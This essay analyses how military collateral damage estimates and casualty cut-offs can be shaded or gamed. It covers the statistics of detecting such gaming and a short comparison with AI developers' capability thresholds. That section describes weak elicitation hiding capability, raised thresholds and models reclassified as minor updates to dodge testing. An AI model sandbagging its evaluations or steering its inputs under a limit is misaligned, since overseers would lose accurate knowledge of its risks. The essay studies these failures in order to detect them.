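# When a Harm Estimate Decides Whether an Action Is Allowed: Military Collateral Damage Estimates and AI Safety Thresholds

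## How an estimate of harm becomes a permission

Some institutions estimate the harm a dangerous action will do, then use the estimate to decide whether to allow it or who must approve it. In the 2003 air war over Iraq, United States military planners estimated the civilian casualties from each planned strike. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reportedly had to personally authorize any target with an estimate above thirty, according to *Conduct of the Air War*, a chapter of Human Rights Watch's December 2003 report on the invasion. Someone lower in the chain of command could approve a strike with a lower estimate.

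The people who estimate the harm often want the action approved, or work for someone who does, so they may be tempted to adjust the estimate until it falls under the limit. It is hard to say how often this happens, partly because there are several different ways to bring an estimate under the limit. For example, planners can change the action so that it does less harm, which is what the limit is meant to encourage.

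We call a rule of this kind a gate. Its threshold, or limit, is the value at which its result changes, which was thirty in Rumsfeld's case. An input is any measurement, assumption or classification that goes into the estimate, such as the number of people who sleep in the house next to the target. A mitigation is a change to the action itself that lowers the harm one should expect from it, such as using a smaller bomb.

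The American military uses "mitigation" more loosely. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), the official manual for these estimates, lists five mitigation techniques. Four change the attack: delaying the fuze so that the warhead buries itself before it explodes, setting it to burst in the air, choosing the direction of approach, and moving the aimpoint. The fifth, shielding, counts the protection provided by walls, trees or buildings between the aimpoint and the civilians. An analyst who notices such a wall may be right to lower the casualty estimate, but noticing it doesn't change the bomb's effects. Unless the planner moves the aimpoint to make use of the wall, the lower estimate comes from a change of input.

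### Forbidding an action and sending it upward

A harm threshold can forbid an attack. In 2013 the Obama administration required "near certainty" that no civilian would be killed or injured in counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities. An article in Just Security, by writers who have served in military operations, gives this as an example of a limit beyond which an attack may not proceed however valuable the target, at least without high-level approval.

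Most military limits only determine how senior the person approving a strike must be. The best known is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV), the casualty estimate above which a strike must go to a higher authority. A former senior military lawyer told BuzzFeed News, in *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*, that the NCV does not settle whether the attack can happen, but is "a way of deciding who can approve the attack." According to the trade publication Defense Daily, the higher authority can range from a one-star general, through the commander of the air operations centre, the regional commander and the defense secretary, to the president.

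A high estimate formally requires only that the planner get approval from higher up, but in practice this can delay or prevent the strike. A target may drive away while the request moves up the chain of command. The people at the top ask what the target is for and how good the intelligence is, and they can refuse. The American manual warns that the estimation method should not be the "sole justification to impede or delay fires" on a lawful target, which suggests that its drafters knew it could have that effect. BuzzFeed News reported that during the campaign against the Islamic State, pilots, military leaders and congressional officials complained that a policy of zero civilian casualties had severely limited the number of strikes.

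The record of the 2003 Iraq war gives a rough idea of where in the approval process strikes were dropped or changed. A senior official at US Central Command, which ran the war, told Human Rights Watch that the work on high-casualty targets began with more than 11,000 aimpoints. Planners threw out many and reduced the expected harm from many others. They ended with a list of 24 to 28 targets, which they briefed up to President Bush, and they hit twenty. The air commander, General Michael Moseley, said that more than fifty raids needed Rumsfeld's approval and that every one received it, as Jehl and Schmitt (2004) reported in *Errors Are Seen in Early Attacks on Iraqi Leaders*. The two accounts do not match, possibly because one counts targets and the other raids. If Moseley's is right, planners had little reason to fear outright refusal at the top. But the need for approval may still have affected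 which strikes went ahead, since planners seem to have dropped or reworked many before anyone in Washington saw them.

### Five ways past a gate

When a harm estimate crosses the threshold for higher approval, someone who still wants the action to go ahead has five options other than getting that approval.

1. Change the action so that it does less harm. In 2003 American and British aircraft bombed at night, when fewer civilians were on the streets.
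2. Change an input. An analyst replaces the standard occupancy figure for a building with a lower one, based on surveillance of that building.
3. Change the method. The 2015 edition of the American manual added a procedure for calculating what percentage of a large facility a strike affects, where the facility serves both soldiers and civilians.
4. Raise the threshold. BuzzFeed News cited reports that the NCV for operations in Iraq had risen to 5, after an initial policy of zero in the campaign against the Islamic State.
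5. Classify the action so that the gate does not apply. Raids on Iraqi leaders in 2003 counted as time-sensitive, and according to Jehl and Schmitt the rule about thirty casualties did not cover them.

Only changing the action is plainly what the rule intends, but the other four can still be honest. Surveillance may show that the standard figure for a building was too high or too low. Just Security gives the example of a building with more civilians in it by day than the tables assume, where the observed figure replaces the table's. A method may also be systematically wrong. Defense Daily quotes an argument that recalibrating the American model would spare commanders false alarms where the model overstates casualties and correct it where it understates them.

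Thresholds can change for reasons unrelated to any one strike. The reported NCV was 30 in Iraq just after the invasion, 6 there after 2010, and as low as 1 in Afghanistan, where US officials worried about a backlash. As for classification, hardly anyone would ask troops under fire to wait for a casualty estimate, and the manual says the method does not limit a commander's right of self-defense.

Skipping the estimate altogether can do harm, though. A Defense Department source told Human Rights Watch that Central Command skipped adequate estimates for some of the strikes on leaders because it thought there was no time. The United States launched fifty such strikes and killed none of the intended targets. The four strikes that Human Rights Watch investigated killed 42 civilians. The missing estimates can't be blamed for all of this. The strikes relied on satellite-phone positions accurate only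 to a hundred metres, in crowded neighborhoods, and a careful casualty estimate would not have helped much if it was made for the wrong house.

So whenever a change brings an estimate under a limit, we need to find out whether it reduced the expected harm or only the estimate. Suppose the limit is thirty civilian casualties and the estimate for a noon strike is forty, nearly all of them people in the office next door. Postponing the strike until midnight may lower both the estimate and the expected harm to five. Striking at noon while entering the night-time population figure also lowers the estimate to five, but the expected harm is still forty casualties.

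A lower estimate is harder to judge when it comes from better information. Suppose a drone watches the office and finds it half empty at noon, so the estimate drops from forty to twenty. Nobody is safer, because the attack hasn't changed, but twenty is closer to the truth. The question is whether the analysts would have sent the drone if the first estimate had been twenty. If they recheck only estimates that are too high for approval, they will correct errors that overstate harm and miss those that understate it. Even if each correction is sound, the approved strikes as a group will be more dangerous than estimated.

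A real change to the attack can also fail the test. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a fuze that bursts in the air spares buildings from blast but increases the danger to people in the open. The manual recommends it for artillery at one stage of the analysis, on the assumption that civilians will have taken cover indoors. If they haven't, the fuze may increase the harm even as it lowers the assessed risk.

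### The military estimate and the law behind it

Collateral damage estimation (CDE) is the military procedure for judging, before an attack, the risk to civilians and civilian property. It serves the international law rule of proportionality, which prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated." The rule appears in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never joined that treaty but generally accepts its targeting rules as customary law. Proportionality depends on what the attacker knew or should have known beforehand, so a strike that causes far more civilian harm than expected may still have been lawful.

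The rule sets no numerical limit. During the drafting, some delegates objected that it compared two things with no common measure, and that an attacker could always override the protection of civilians by claiming a large enough advantage. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, call these fair concerns and say that subjectivity remains a key obstacle to applying the rule. They also note that heavy civilian harm can be lawful when the target matters enough, and slight harm can be unlawful when it matters little. An NCV limits expected casualties without considering military advantage, so a strike below the cut-off may be illegal and one far above it may be legal. The casualty estimate is therefore used in two checks. In the legal check, a commander weighs the estimate against the advantage to decide whether the strike is forbidden. In the administrative check,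 the estimate is compared with the NCV, which a clerk could do, and a strike above the cut-off goes to a higher authority.

*Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a set of Joint Staff briefing slides, reduces the procedure to five questions. Has the attacker positively identified the target? Are civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects? Would a different weapon or method of attack spare them and still accomplish the mission? If not, how many civilians will the attack injure or kill? Is that harm excessive, and does the decision need to go to the next level of command?

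Analysts work through up to five levels. At each of the first four, they draw a hazard area around the target, with a radius that depends on the weapon, and look for civilian objects inside it. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the method supports the attack, under whatever restrictions that level imposes. If there are some, the estimate is "high" and the analyst moves to the next level, which places tighter conditions on the choice of weapon, the fuze or the direction of attack. The analyst predicts the number of civilian casualties only at the last level, by computing a casualty estimate (CE) from the affected area, its population density and a multiplier. If the CE is above the NCV, the target is classed as "CDE 5 High" and the strike goes up the chain of command for review.

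The president or the defense secretary normally sets the NCV, and a regional commander may do so if they have not. Analysts in the operations centres produce the estimates. Under the manual, commanders should not mistake the results for "an exact science". The estimates deliberately exclude harm to passers-by whose presence nobody could predict, and harm from secondary explosions, on the ground that no one can consistently measure or predict such explosions. In June 2015 an airstrike on an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, set off a secondary explosion that injured people living nearby. In The Intercept (2022), Annie Shiel of the Center for Civilians in Conflict called the omission "stunning" given that the target was an explosives factory. Because secondary explosions are left out, the estimate for such a strike can be low even if nobody has tampered with the inputs.

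### The AI developer's capability threshold

Several developers of the most advanced AI systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have set up similar checks. Each has published a frontier safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities or risks to the safeguards the company says it will require. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. A threshold might concern how much a model could help someone with little training make a biological weapon. Evaluators test the model, and the company compares the results with the threshold before deciding whether to release it.

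The AI estimate also depends on its inputs. Evaluators choose the tasks, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts it gets, and how much effort to put into elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. Weak elicitation lowers the score without making the model less capable. A filter that reliably blocks questions about pathogens is more like using a smaller bomb, because it changes what users can get from the system. A developer could also raise the threshold by rewriting its framework, or avoid a full round of tests by treating a new model as a minor update.

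The comparison with air strikes is limited because a casualty estimate predicts how many people one attack will harm, while a capability test measures what a model can do, and the harm then depends on who uses the model and for what. Developers also tend to describe their thresholds in words, so someone must judge whether a set of scores amounts to the ability described. The developer usually writes the policy, runs or commissions the tests and makes the decision, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

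### What could show how often it happens

Stories of distorted estimates cannot show how often distortion happens, because nobody tells stories about the estimates that passed without trouble. A full set of reported values is better evidence. If people push failing numbers just under a limit, the values should show bunching, with too many on the permitted side of the threshold and too few on the other. But bunching can also appear when planners change the action rather than the number, since planners who honestly mitigate a strike expected to cause forty casualties may stop once they reach twenty-nine, just under the limit. Distinguishing the two requires either successive versions of an estimate with a record of what changed between them, or a second estimate of the same action by someone with no stake in it. Comparing estimates with what later happened also helps, provided someone has counted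 the harm properly. Experiments can go further by varying the incentive while everything else stays the same.

For military strikes, very little of this is public. Moseley's figure of more than fifty covers raids above the limit, but a count of estimates in the high twenties would be more informative. The Pentagon has traditionally classified its NCVs, and the current edition of the manual is classified too, as Defense Daily notes. Defense Daily reported that the Pentagon removed the NCV from its doctrine in 2018, a change that drew little attention, but Just Security says that authority to approve a strike still depends on tolerance levels for civilian casualties in the rules of engagement. The department also maintains that it does not need statistics on how well its estimation aids perform in operations. Some relevant records should still exist, because the 2015 manual tells analysts who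 choose between stronger and weaker building types to note their assumptions and file them in the target's electronic folder, where an auditor with the right clearance could look for them.

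## Theory: why a cut-off distorts the estimates behind it

Even without those records, simple arithmetic gives an idea of what tampering would look like in them and how estimates can go wrong when nobody tampers.

### A model of shading

Suppose an analyst knows that a strike will cause h civilian casualties, and that a strike estimated at or below a limit T needs no higher approval. Getting the strike through is worth B to the analyst. The analyst can shade the estimate by reporting a figure that is too low by d, but this carries a penalty of (c/2)d². The penalty might be the risk that a reviewer notices, the effort of finding a defensible reason, or a bad conscience. Because d is squared, doubling the shading quadruples the penalty.

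An analyst whose strike is under the limit gains nothing by shading the estimate. If the strike is over the limit, the analyst needs to shade by exactly h − T, since shading further increases the analyst's loss and brings no extra benefit. Shading is worthwhile as long as this loss, (c/2)(h − T)², is no more than B. The analyst therefore shades when h lies between T and T + √(2B/c).

If T = 30, B = 8 and c = 1, the analyst will understate harm by at most the square root of 16, or 4, and so reports 30 for strikes with a true harm of 31 to 34. The loss from reporting 30 is 0.5 when the true harm is 31, 2 at 32, 4.5 at 33, and 8 at 34, where it equals the gain. At 35 the loss would be 12.5, so the analyst reports the true figure and the strike goes up the chain of command. If there were ten strikes at each true value from 25 to 40, there would be fifty reports of 30, none from 31 to 34, and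 ten at each remaining value.

The distortion in this example is fairly small. The fifty strikes reported at 30 would actually cause an average of 32 casualties each, and a strike expected to cause 60 would still go to a higher authority. Because of the square root, raising the stakes increases the distortion less than proportionally. The analyst would shade strikes of up to 38 only if B quadrupled to 32 or c fell to a quarter of its value.

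But this depends on the analyst being able to lower the estimate one casualty at a time. Suppose the only doubtful input is whether people sleep in a certain building, and changing it halves the estimate. One questionable judgment then lowers an estimate of fifty casualties to twenty-five. Shading of this kind can hide much more harm, and the shaded reports would be spread out below the limit instead of piling up at it.

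### How honest estimates pass too often

The analyst in the model knows the true harm and lies about it. Real analysts are uncertain about the harm, and this uncertainty can have a similar effect even when they report their estimates honestly.

Suppose the limit is 10 casualties and a strike would cause 12. Honest estimates are right on average, but their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, so a single estimate will be 10 or less about 25% of the time. If three analysts work independently and the planner submits the lowest of their figures, the strike passes unless all three figures are above 10. The chance that all three are above 10 is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%, so the strike passes about 58% of the time.

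| Independent estimates | Chance that the lowest is 10 or less | Average value of the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 12.0 |
| 2 | 44% | 10.3 |
| 3 | 58% | 9.5 |
| 5 | 77% | 8.5 |
| 10 | 95% | 7.4 |

The chance of passing is the same 58% if the planner requests the estimates one at a time, asking for a new one whenever the last was too high and giving up after the third. Each request may seem reasonable, since the previous estimate could well have had a flaw. If the planner averaged the three figures instead, the strike would pass only about 12% of the time, because the errors would partly cancel. So extra estimates can make the decision better or worse, depending on whether the planner discards the high ones or includes them in the average.

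This is a case of the optimizer's curse, a term from Smith and Winkler (2006). Their paper, *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the best estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. That option usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its estimate is too favorable. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces the paper's simplest example, in which every option is really worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of one. On average, the highest estimate is 0.85 with three options and 1.54 with ten. The last column of the table applies the same figures to casualties.

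The curse also affects planners who honestly look for a safer way to attack. A proof that Ben-Haim gives for benefits carries over to harm. Suppose a planner compares several plans, each with an unbiased estimate of harm, and picks the one with the lowest estimate. The chosen plan does at least as much harm as the plan that is truly safest, and its estimate is no higher. Its harm therefore exceeds its estimate by at least as much as the safest plan's harm exceeds its own estimate. That excess averages zero for the safest plan, because the estimates are unbiased, so it averages zero or more for the chosen plan. Some of the improvement the planner sees on paper may be luck.

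Even a single estimate can mislead if it has to pass a limit. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes how people systematically overvalue an uncertain prospect whenever they choose it because its estimate clears a threshold. In the example above, the single estimates that pass average about 8.2, although the true harm is 12.

These figures assume that the errors are independent, but Smith and Winkler expected estimates to share some of their errors in practice, which shrinks the effect. For example, three analysts who use the same population table will share its mistakes. If the correlation between their errors were one half, the lowest of their three estimates would pass about 47% of the time. If their errors were identical, it would pass 25% of the time, the same as for a single analyst.

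Smith and Winkler propose correcting for the curse by combining each estimate with the harm expected beforehand. Suppose that strikes of a certain type cause 14 casualties on average, and that the true harm varies around this average as much as the estimates vary around the true harm. The best guess is then halfway between the average and the estimate, so an estimate of 9 becomes 11.5 and the strike exceeds the cut-off. Ben-Haim asks where the prior probabilities come from, which is a fair question when the target is unusual. The correction also requires the approving officer to know about any estimates that the planner discarded.

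As the earlier example of the drone over the office suggested, rechecking only the estimates above the limit leaves underestimates below it uncorrected. Suppose 100 strikes would each cause 8 casualties and 100 would each cause 12, with the same limit of 10 and the same errors as before. Without rechecks, about 75 of the safer strikes and about 25 of the more dangerous ones pass. If analysts recheck every estimate above 10 and the recheck is always right, all 100 safer strikes pass, but so do the same 25 dangerous ones. If the rechecks can be wrong, some of the other 75 dangerous strikes may pass too.

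### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and motivated reasoning

Social scientists had already noticed distortions like these in other fields. The economist Charles Goodhart worked at the Bank of England in the early 1970s, when central banks were beginning to use measures of the money supply to steer the economy. Goodhart recalls in the memoir *Whither Now?* that formulas relating money to the rest of the economy stopped holding in most developed countries, and that the formula for whichever measure the central bank had chosen to rely on almost always failed worst. In Britain, banks competed so hard for large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money again. This increased the official measure of money without funding any spending.

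Goodhart turned the observation into a joke for a conference in 1975. As the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018) explains, the idea is that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people start using it to control something. A formula that predicted casualties well in trials may therefore predict them worse once permission to strike depends on the result. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," is too sweeping for this case, because in the shading model the estimates become inaccurate only for strikes near the limit and stay perfectly accurate for those well below or well above it.

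The entry also points out that authorities who set a target want to show that they have met it, so they may ignore manipulation of the figures when they see it. A headquarters that has promised very low civilian casualties may have the same incentive, which would make it a poor choice of auditor.

Campbell's law, which the psychologist Donald Campbell formulated in the same decade, holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure they will face to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. Campbell compared Chicago's election returns with its census. Officials took elaborate precautions over the votes and few over the census, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always decided who got jobs and money, while until recently nobody had used the census for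 political decisions.

One of Campbell's examples was the body count in Vietnam. The American military introduced it as a cautious, verifiable replacement for wildly inflated estimates of enemy casualties. Commanders then began to judge units by it, which gave soldiers a reason to kill people to raise the count. This change in behaviour is the second half of the law, and the shading model leaves it out because it holds the strikes fixed. Applied to collateral damage estimates, the law suggests that planners will drift towards attacks whose harm the method doesn't count, such as harm from secondary explosions. Campbell admitted that the evidence for the law was mostly anecdotal, and the law doesn't indicate how large the effect should be.

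Neither law explains how a conscientious analyst can produce a convenient number. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) reviewed psychological experiments on people who wanted to reach a particular conclusion. Kunda argued that they try to build a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if they succeed. But without realizing it, they search their memories selectively for facts and rules that support the conclusion they want.

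In one of Kunda's studies, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, while men's consumption made no difference. The gap among women appeared only when the article described the risks as serious. In another experiment, by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two studies of whether it deterred crime. Their criticisms, such as small samples and missing controls, were legitimate, but they found more fault with the methods of whichever study contradicted their view.

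An analyst with an estimate of 33 and a limit of 30 could do the same thing. They go back over the inputs, find a population figure that really does look too high, correct it and stop. Had the estimate been 28, the same figure would have seemed fine. If Kunda is right, how far an analyst can shift an estimate this way depends on how much the evidence leaves open. In the shading model, c is low where an input is a matter of judgment and high where a photograph settles it. An analyst would also find it much harder to justify lowering an estimate to 30 from 90 than from 33.

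In the studies Kunda reviewed, people who expected to justify their judgments to others often reasoned more carefully and showed less bias, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence. A requirement to defend every input might therefore work better if analysts know about it from the start, though people can think hard and still lean towards the answer they want. Kunda also acknowledges that prior beliefs, rather than wishes, could explain the results of many individual experiments. The few studies that tried to rule this out found similar results, so wishes probably do matter. But none of these studies involved professionals working under written procedures, so they are a poor guide to how large the bias would be in a targeting cell.

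### Measuring the heap

Economists devised the standard method for measuring bunching to study taxes, and have since applied it to other fields (Kleven 2016, *Bunching*). Kleven distinguishes kinks, where the slope of a person's options changes at a threshold, from notches, where the level jumps. A gate is a notch, because the whole benefit B is gained or lost at the limit.

The researcher counts the reports at each value and sets aside those in a window around the threshold. The researcher then fits a smooth curve, usually a polynomial, to the remaining counts and extends it across the window. The curve estimates how many reports there would have been at each value without the threshold. The excess of actual reports over the curve on the permitted side is the bunching, and the shortfall on the other side is the missing mass. In the example with ten strikes at each value, the curve would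 be flat at ten. The fifty reports at 30 would exceed the curve by forty, which equals the number missing from 31 to 34.

Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, studied income tax notches in Pakistan, where crossing a cut-off made a person's tax bill jump. They found large, sharp bunching below the cut-offs and fewer people than expected above them. Some people still stayed in a range where they would have been better off earning less, and Kleven and Waseem used the number of people in that range to estimate how many failed to respond to the incentive. The same method could work for a gate. If the curve implies forty estimates between 31 and 34 and the files contain thirty, then most of the analysts with a reason to shade their estimates were unwilling or unable to do so.

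Real data rarely have the clean gap of the model. *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) notes that bunching is typically diffuse, with no hole above the threshold, and that errors and frictions can explain this. An auditor who finds some estimates of 31 and 32 therefore can't conclude that nobody is shading.

The results also depend on the curve and the window that the researcher chooses. Thirty is a round number, so some analysts may write it when they mean "about thirty". To check for this, a researcher could look for similar heaps at 20 and 40, or see whether the heap moves when the limit does. The method is nearly useless with a limit of zero or one, which American forces have reportedly used at times, because most strikes may truly have an estimate of zero and there are no values further below the limit from which to draw a curve.

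The main weakness, as already mentioned, is that planners who honestly redesign strikes until they just pass produce the same heap of estimates just below the cut-off. Let d now be a real reduction in harm, achieved by using a smaller bomb or striking at a different hour, and let (c/2)d² be the trouble it causes the planner. The algebra does not change, so the model predicts exactly the same reports as it did when analysts were lying.

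### Comparing the harm with the estimate

The two cases differ in the harm that follows. If planners redesigned the strikes reported at 30, those strikes should cause about 30 casualties on average. If analysts shaded the estimates down, the strikes should cause more, which in the example would be 32.

The comparison has to include strikes far from the limit, because the method may be inaccurate at every level of harm. Suppose it always understates harm by a sixth, perhaps because it leaves out secondary explosions. Strikes estimated at 10 then cause 12 casualties on average, strikes estimated at 20 cause 24, and strikes estimated at 30 should cause 36 even if no one shaded the estimates. Only an average above 36 would suggest shading. Strikes estimated well below the limit are the most useful for this comparison, since many of those above it never take place.

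Researchers often study a cut-off by comparing cases just under it with cases just over it, which works if chance decides which side a case falls on. *Identifying Causal Effects under Kink Setting* (2024) explains that the usual assumptions fail when people can choose their side, which is the behaviour one wants to detect in strikes near the limit.

Excess harm from actions estimated to fall just under the limit would not prove that anyone lied. Repeated honest estimates could cause it, as could a real redesign that worked less well than the planners hoped. In each case the estimate fell by more than the harm did, which is what matters to the people near the target. An investigator would need the successive versions of the estimate to find out why.

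The test also needs a lot of data. If casualties per strike have a standard deviation of 15, it would take about 225 strikes with a reported estimate of 30 to bring the standard error of their average down to one casualty, which is barely enough to detect an excess of two. Larger distortions could be detected with fewer strikes, but only if casualties are counted as carefully after strikes near the limit as after others, and good counts are scarce for air strikes.

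## What the American manual lets an analyst choose

The inputs to an estimate determine how far an analyst could move it in practice and how easily a reviewer would notice. The December 2015 edition of the military's manual is the best public guide to the inputs for American strikes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff first issued the manual under its present title in February 2009, to replace a 2007 manual on estimating casualties from conventional weapons. The 2015 edition added lessons from Iraq, Afghanistan, Libya and the campaign against the Islamic State. It is marked as not approved for public release, but the Pentagon has since released a copy.

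### The radius and the hazard area

The first four levels of analysis use a distance called the collateral effects radius rather than a count of people. Beyond this radius, the danger to civilians from a given weapon falls below a set level. A technical group run by the armed services works out the radii from weapons tests, combat observations and computer models. Each radius includes the reach of the warhead's effects and the distance by which the weapon may miss. The miss distance is the square root of the sum of two squared errors, the error in the target's coordinates and the weapon's error in hitting them. Errors of 6 and 8 metres would add 10 metres to the radius rather than 14.

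The analyst draws the radius around the aimpoint, or around the outline of the whole target, to mark out the hazard area.

People outside the area can still be hurt. At the first three levels, the radius ends where the chance of a serious wound falls below 10% for someone standing in the open in a summer-weight uniform. At the fourth, it ends at a 1% threshold for structural damage from blast. Suppose twenty people stand just outside the area at one of the first three levels, each with a 9% chance of a serious wound. On average, the strike would seriously wound about two of them, yet it would rate "low" and nobody would compute a casualty estimate. The true risk should usually be smaller, because the technical group rounds the radii up and assumes the least accurate guidance system for each guided warhead.

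So the estimate has a threshold separate from the NCV. In France, the defence staff sets this threshold as a matter of policy. According to *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), from the French forces' joint doctrine centre (CICDE), the staff decides what probability of injury or death to accept for civilians, such as 0.1%, 1% or 10%. Moving from 1% to 10% would shrink the hazard area and could change the estimate for the same attack from high to low. An American analyst can't change the percentages, because they are built into the tables.

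### The first four levels

Each level adds restrictions on the attack, which usually allow a smaller radius.

1. The analyst confirms that someone has positively identified the target and that the rules of engagement allow an attack. They also check whether the target serves civilians, and whether hitting it could cause a wider disaster such as a flood or a toxic cloud. One large radius covers nearly every conventional weapon in the American inventory. If there are no civilian objects inside it and no other concerns, planners may use any of those weapons.
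2. Planners must use precision-guided weapons, but the analyst doesn't yet choose a warhead. There is one radius for cluster weapons and one for weapons with a single warhead.
3. The analyst looks up a particular warhead and fuze. A delayed fuze gives a smaller radius if the warhead buries itself before exploding, because the ground absorbs the fragments. Unguided bombs and artillery have their own tables.
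4. Bombs must normally explode underground or inside the target building. The main remaining danger is that the blast will bring down nearby buildings, so the radius for a guided bomb depends on how those buildings are constructed. The method assumes that civilians are indoors. If an outdoor site such as a park lies within the level 3 hazard area, the analyst must go on to a casualty estimate.

Under these restrictions, a buried bomb may do too little damage to the target, and an aircraft may have to fly closer to enemy defences to deliver a particular weapon. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore say that the risk to the mission and to friendly forces rises with each level. When an estimate is "undesirably high", the analyst must discuss other options with the specialist who chose the weapon.

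At Level 2, analysts can draw the hazard area around the whole target (the outline method) or draw a circle around each point where a bomb is meant to land (the aimpoint method). They use the aimpoint method when the outline method can't produce a low estimate.

The procedure is a form of one-sided rechecking, since only high estimates go on to another method or level. Overstating the danger at the early levels does little harm, because each recheck removes some of the excess. Level 1 should overstate it for most weapons, since its radius has to cover the largest ones. But the tables assume rolling terrain and soft soil, and the true radius can be much larger on flat, open ground. A low result there could be wrong, and the procedure wouldn't send the analyst back to check it.

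### The casualty formula

Besides the targets that fail the first four levels, some need a level 5 casualty estimate in any case, including facilities that serve both soldiers and civilians. For each affected building or outdoor area, the formula is:

CE = (affected square feet / 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

Population density is the number of people per 1,000 square feet. It comes from a regional table that has a row for each type of place, such as homes, schools and hospitals, with separate values for day, night and special events.

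The casualty factor is the share of those people who are likely to become casualties, and it is either 1.0 or 0.25. For a building near the target, the analyst divides the radius in half to make an inner circle and an outer ring. The factor is 1.0 if any part of the building lies in the inner circle, and 0.25 if only the outer ring touches it. For outdoor areas it is always 1.0. The analyst adds up the results, includes any human shields who count as civilians, and rounds up to a whole number. The total includes people who are injured as well as those who are killed.

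An apartment block 100 feet long and 50 feet wide, with four floors, has a total floor area of 20,000 square feet. If half of it lies within the radius, the affected area is 10,000 square feet, or ten units of 1,000. The released manual does not include the real density tables, so this example uses invented densities of 4 people per 1,000 square feet at night and 2 by day. With a casualty factor of 1.0, the estimate is 10 × 4 = 40 at night and 10 × 2 = 20 by day. If only the outer ring touches the block, the factor is 0.25 and the estimates fall to 10 at night and 5 by day.

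If the NCV is 30 and the factor is 1.0, the night estimate is too high but the day estimate passes, so the analyst rates the strike "CDE 5 Low" and adds the restriction "Day attack only". An estimate of exactly 30 would also pass. If both estimates were too high but a festival would draw most residents away, planners could attack only during the festival. The analyst rates the strike "CDE 5 High" only when every available estimate exceeds the NCV.

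The analyst is therefore looking for the time with the lowest estimate, which tends to be too low because of the optimizer's curse. But restricting the attack to that time changes the attack itself, and a real difference in harm between night and day could easily be larger than this error.

### What each choice does to the number

The table starts from the night estimate of 40 and changes one thing at a time. All the values are invented.

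| Choice | New estimate | Does the expected harm change? |
|---|---|---|
| Enter 45% of the block as affected instead of 50% | 36 | No |
| Enter a local density of 3 instead of 4 | 30 | No |
| Classify the block as sturdier, so that the radius reaches only 30% of it | 24 | No |
| Attack by day | 20 | Yes, if the block is emptier by day |
| Move the aimpoint so that only the outer ring touches the block | About 10 | Yes, but perhaps by less than the estimate |
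| Decide that another building shields the block | 0 | No, unless planners moved the aimpoint to use the shielding |

The analyst estimates the fraction affected and rounds it to a multiple of 5%, but the manual doesn't specify whether to round up or down. In this example, each 5% step changes the nighttime figure by four people. A reviewer with the same image could redraw the circle and catch a large error, so an analyst would have trouble hiding one here.

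Density is much harder to check. The table gives cultural norms, which a regional command may adjust using its own experience and intelligence. If a ground commander has a better figure for a particular building, the analyst should use it. The standard figures may be poor. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 Iraq war, told Defense Daily that planners used historical census figures, and that he was sure these were very old and biased the models. An analyst with no local information still has to choose a row of the table, which lists middle-class houses, poor urban houses, village houses and apartments separately.

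At level 4, the radius depends on the building's construction, and a sturdier building has a smaller radius. When the buildings near a target differ, the analyst may base the radius on the nearest or the weakest one, or assess each separately. Assuming weaker construction can give a higher casualty estimate. If the analyst can't identify a building's construction, they use an average value for an "unknown" type. The average is reasonable over many buildings, but may understate the danger to people in an unusually flimsy one.

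Attacking when fewer people are present reduces the actual harm. But unless a command has a better assessment, "day" lasts until the end of evening nautical twilight, when the sky is nearly dark and families may already be home. A strike at dusk could pass on the day estimate of 20 even if the number of people in the block was closer to the night estimate.

Moving the aimpoint can also lower the estimate by more than it lowers the harm. Suppose the nearest wall of the block is just within the inner circle. If planners move the aimpoint a foot or two away, the wall is in the outer ring and the estimate drops from 40 to about 10. The residents are slightly safer, but such a small move is very unlikely to prevent thirty casualties. The true risk presumably declines gradually with distance, while the formula lowers the estimate all at once at the edge of the inner circle.

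Shielding has an even larger effect, because analysts leave a shielded building out of the casualty estimate. They may judge the shielding by hand or with software. The technical group has to approve the software because, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff note, common line-of-sight tools may not accurately reproduce the effects of the weapon and fuze.

Because the formula multiplies its inputs, small changes compound. An analyst who enters 45% instead of 50%, and a density of 3.3 instead of 4, gets 29.7, which rounds up to 30 and passes. These changes cut one input by a tenth and the other by less than a fifth, but they lower the estimate by about a quarter. This resembles the gradual shading in the earlier model, while a decision about shielding or the outer ring is more like the single questionable judgment that halved an estimate.

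When the NCV is zero, small changes no longer bring an estimate within the limit. The fraction affected is at least 0.05 and the casualty factor at least 0.25, so any building with a positive density adds something to the total, which then rounds up to at least one. The estimate can be zero only if every building is outside the hazard area, shielded or apparently empty. A reviewer should therefore worry less about rounding and more about how the analyst decided that buildings were empty.

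### Which people count

The formula applies to people near the target. People inside it count only if the analyst classifies the target as dual-use, serving both military and civilian purposes, or if they are certain kinds of human shields. In a dual-use building, the casualty factor is always 1.0, and everyone in the affected part counts as a civilian unless intelligence shows otherwise. If commanders decide that a former school now serves only the enemy, it isn't dual-use and its occupants aren't counted.

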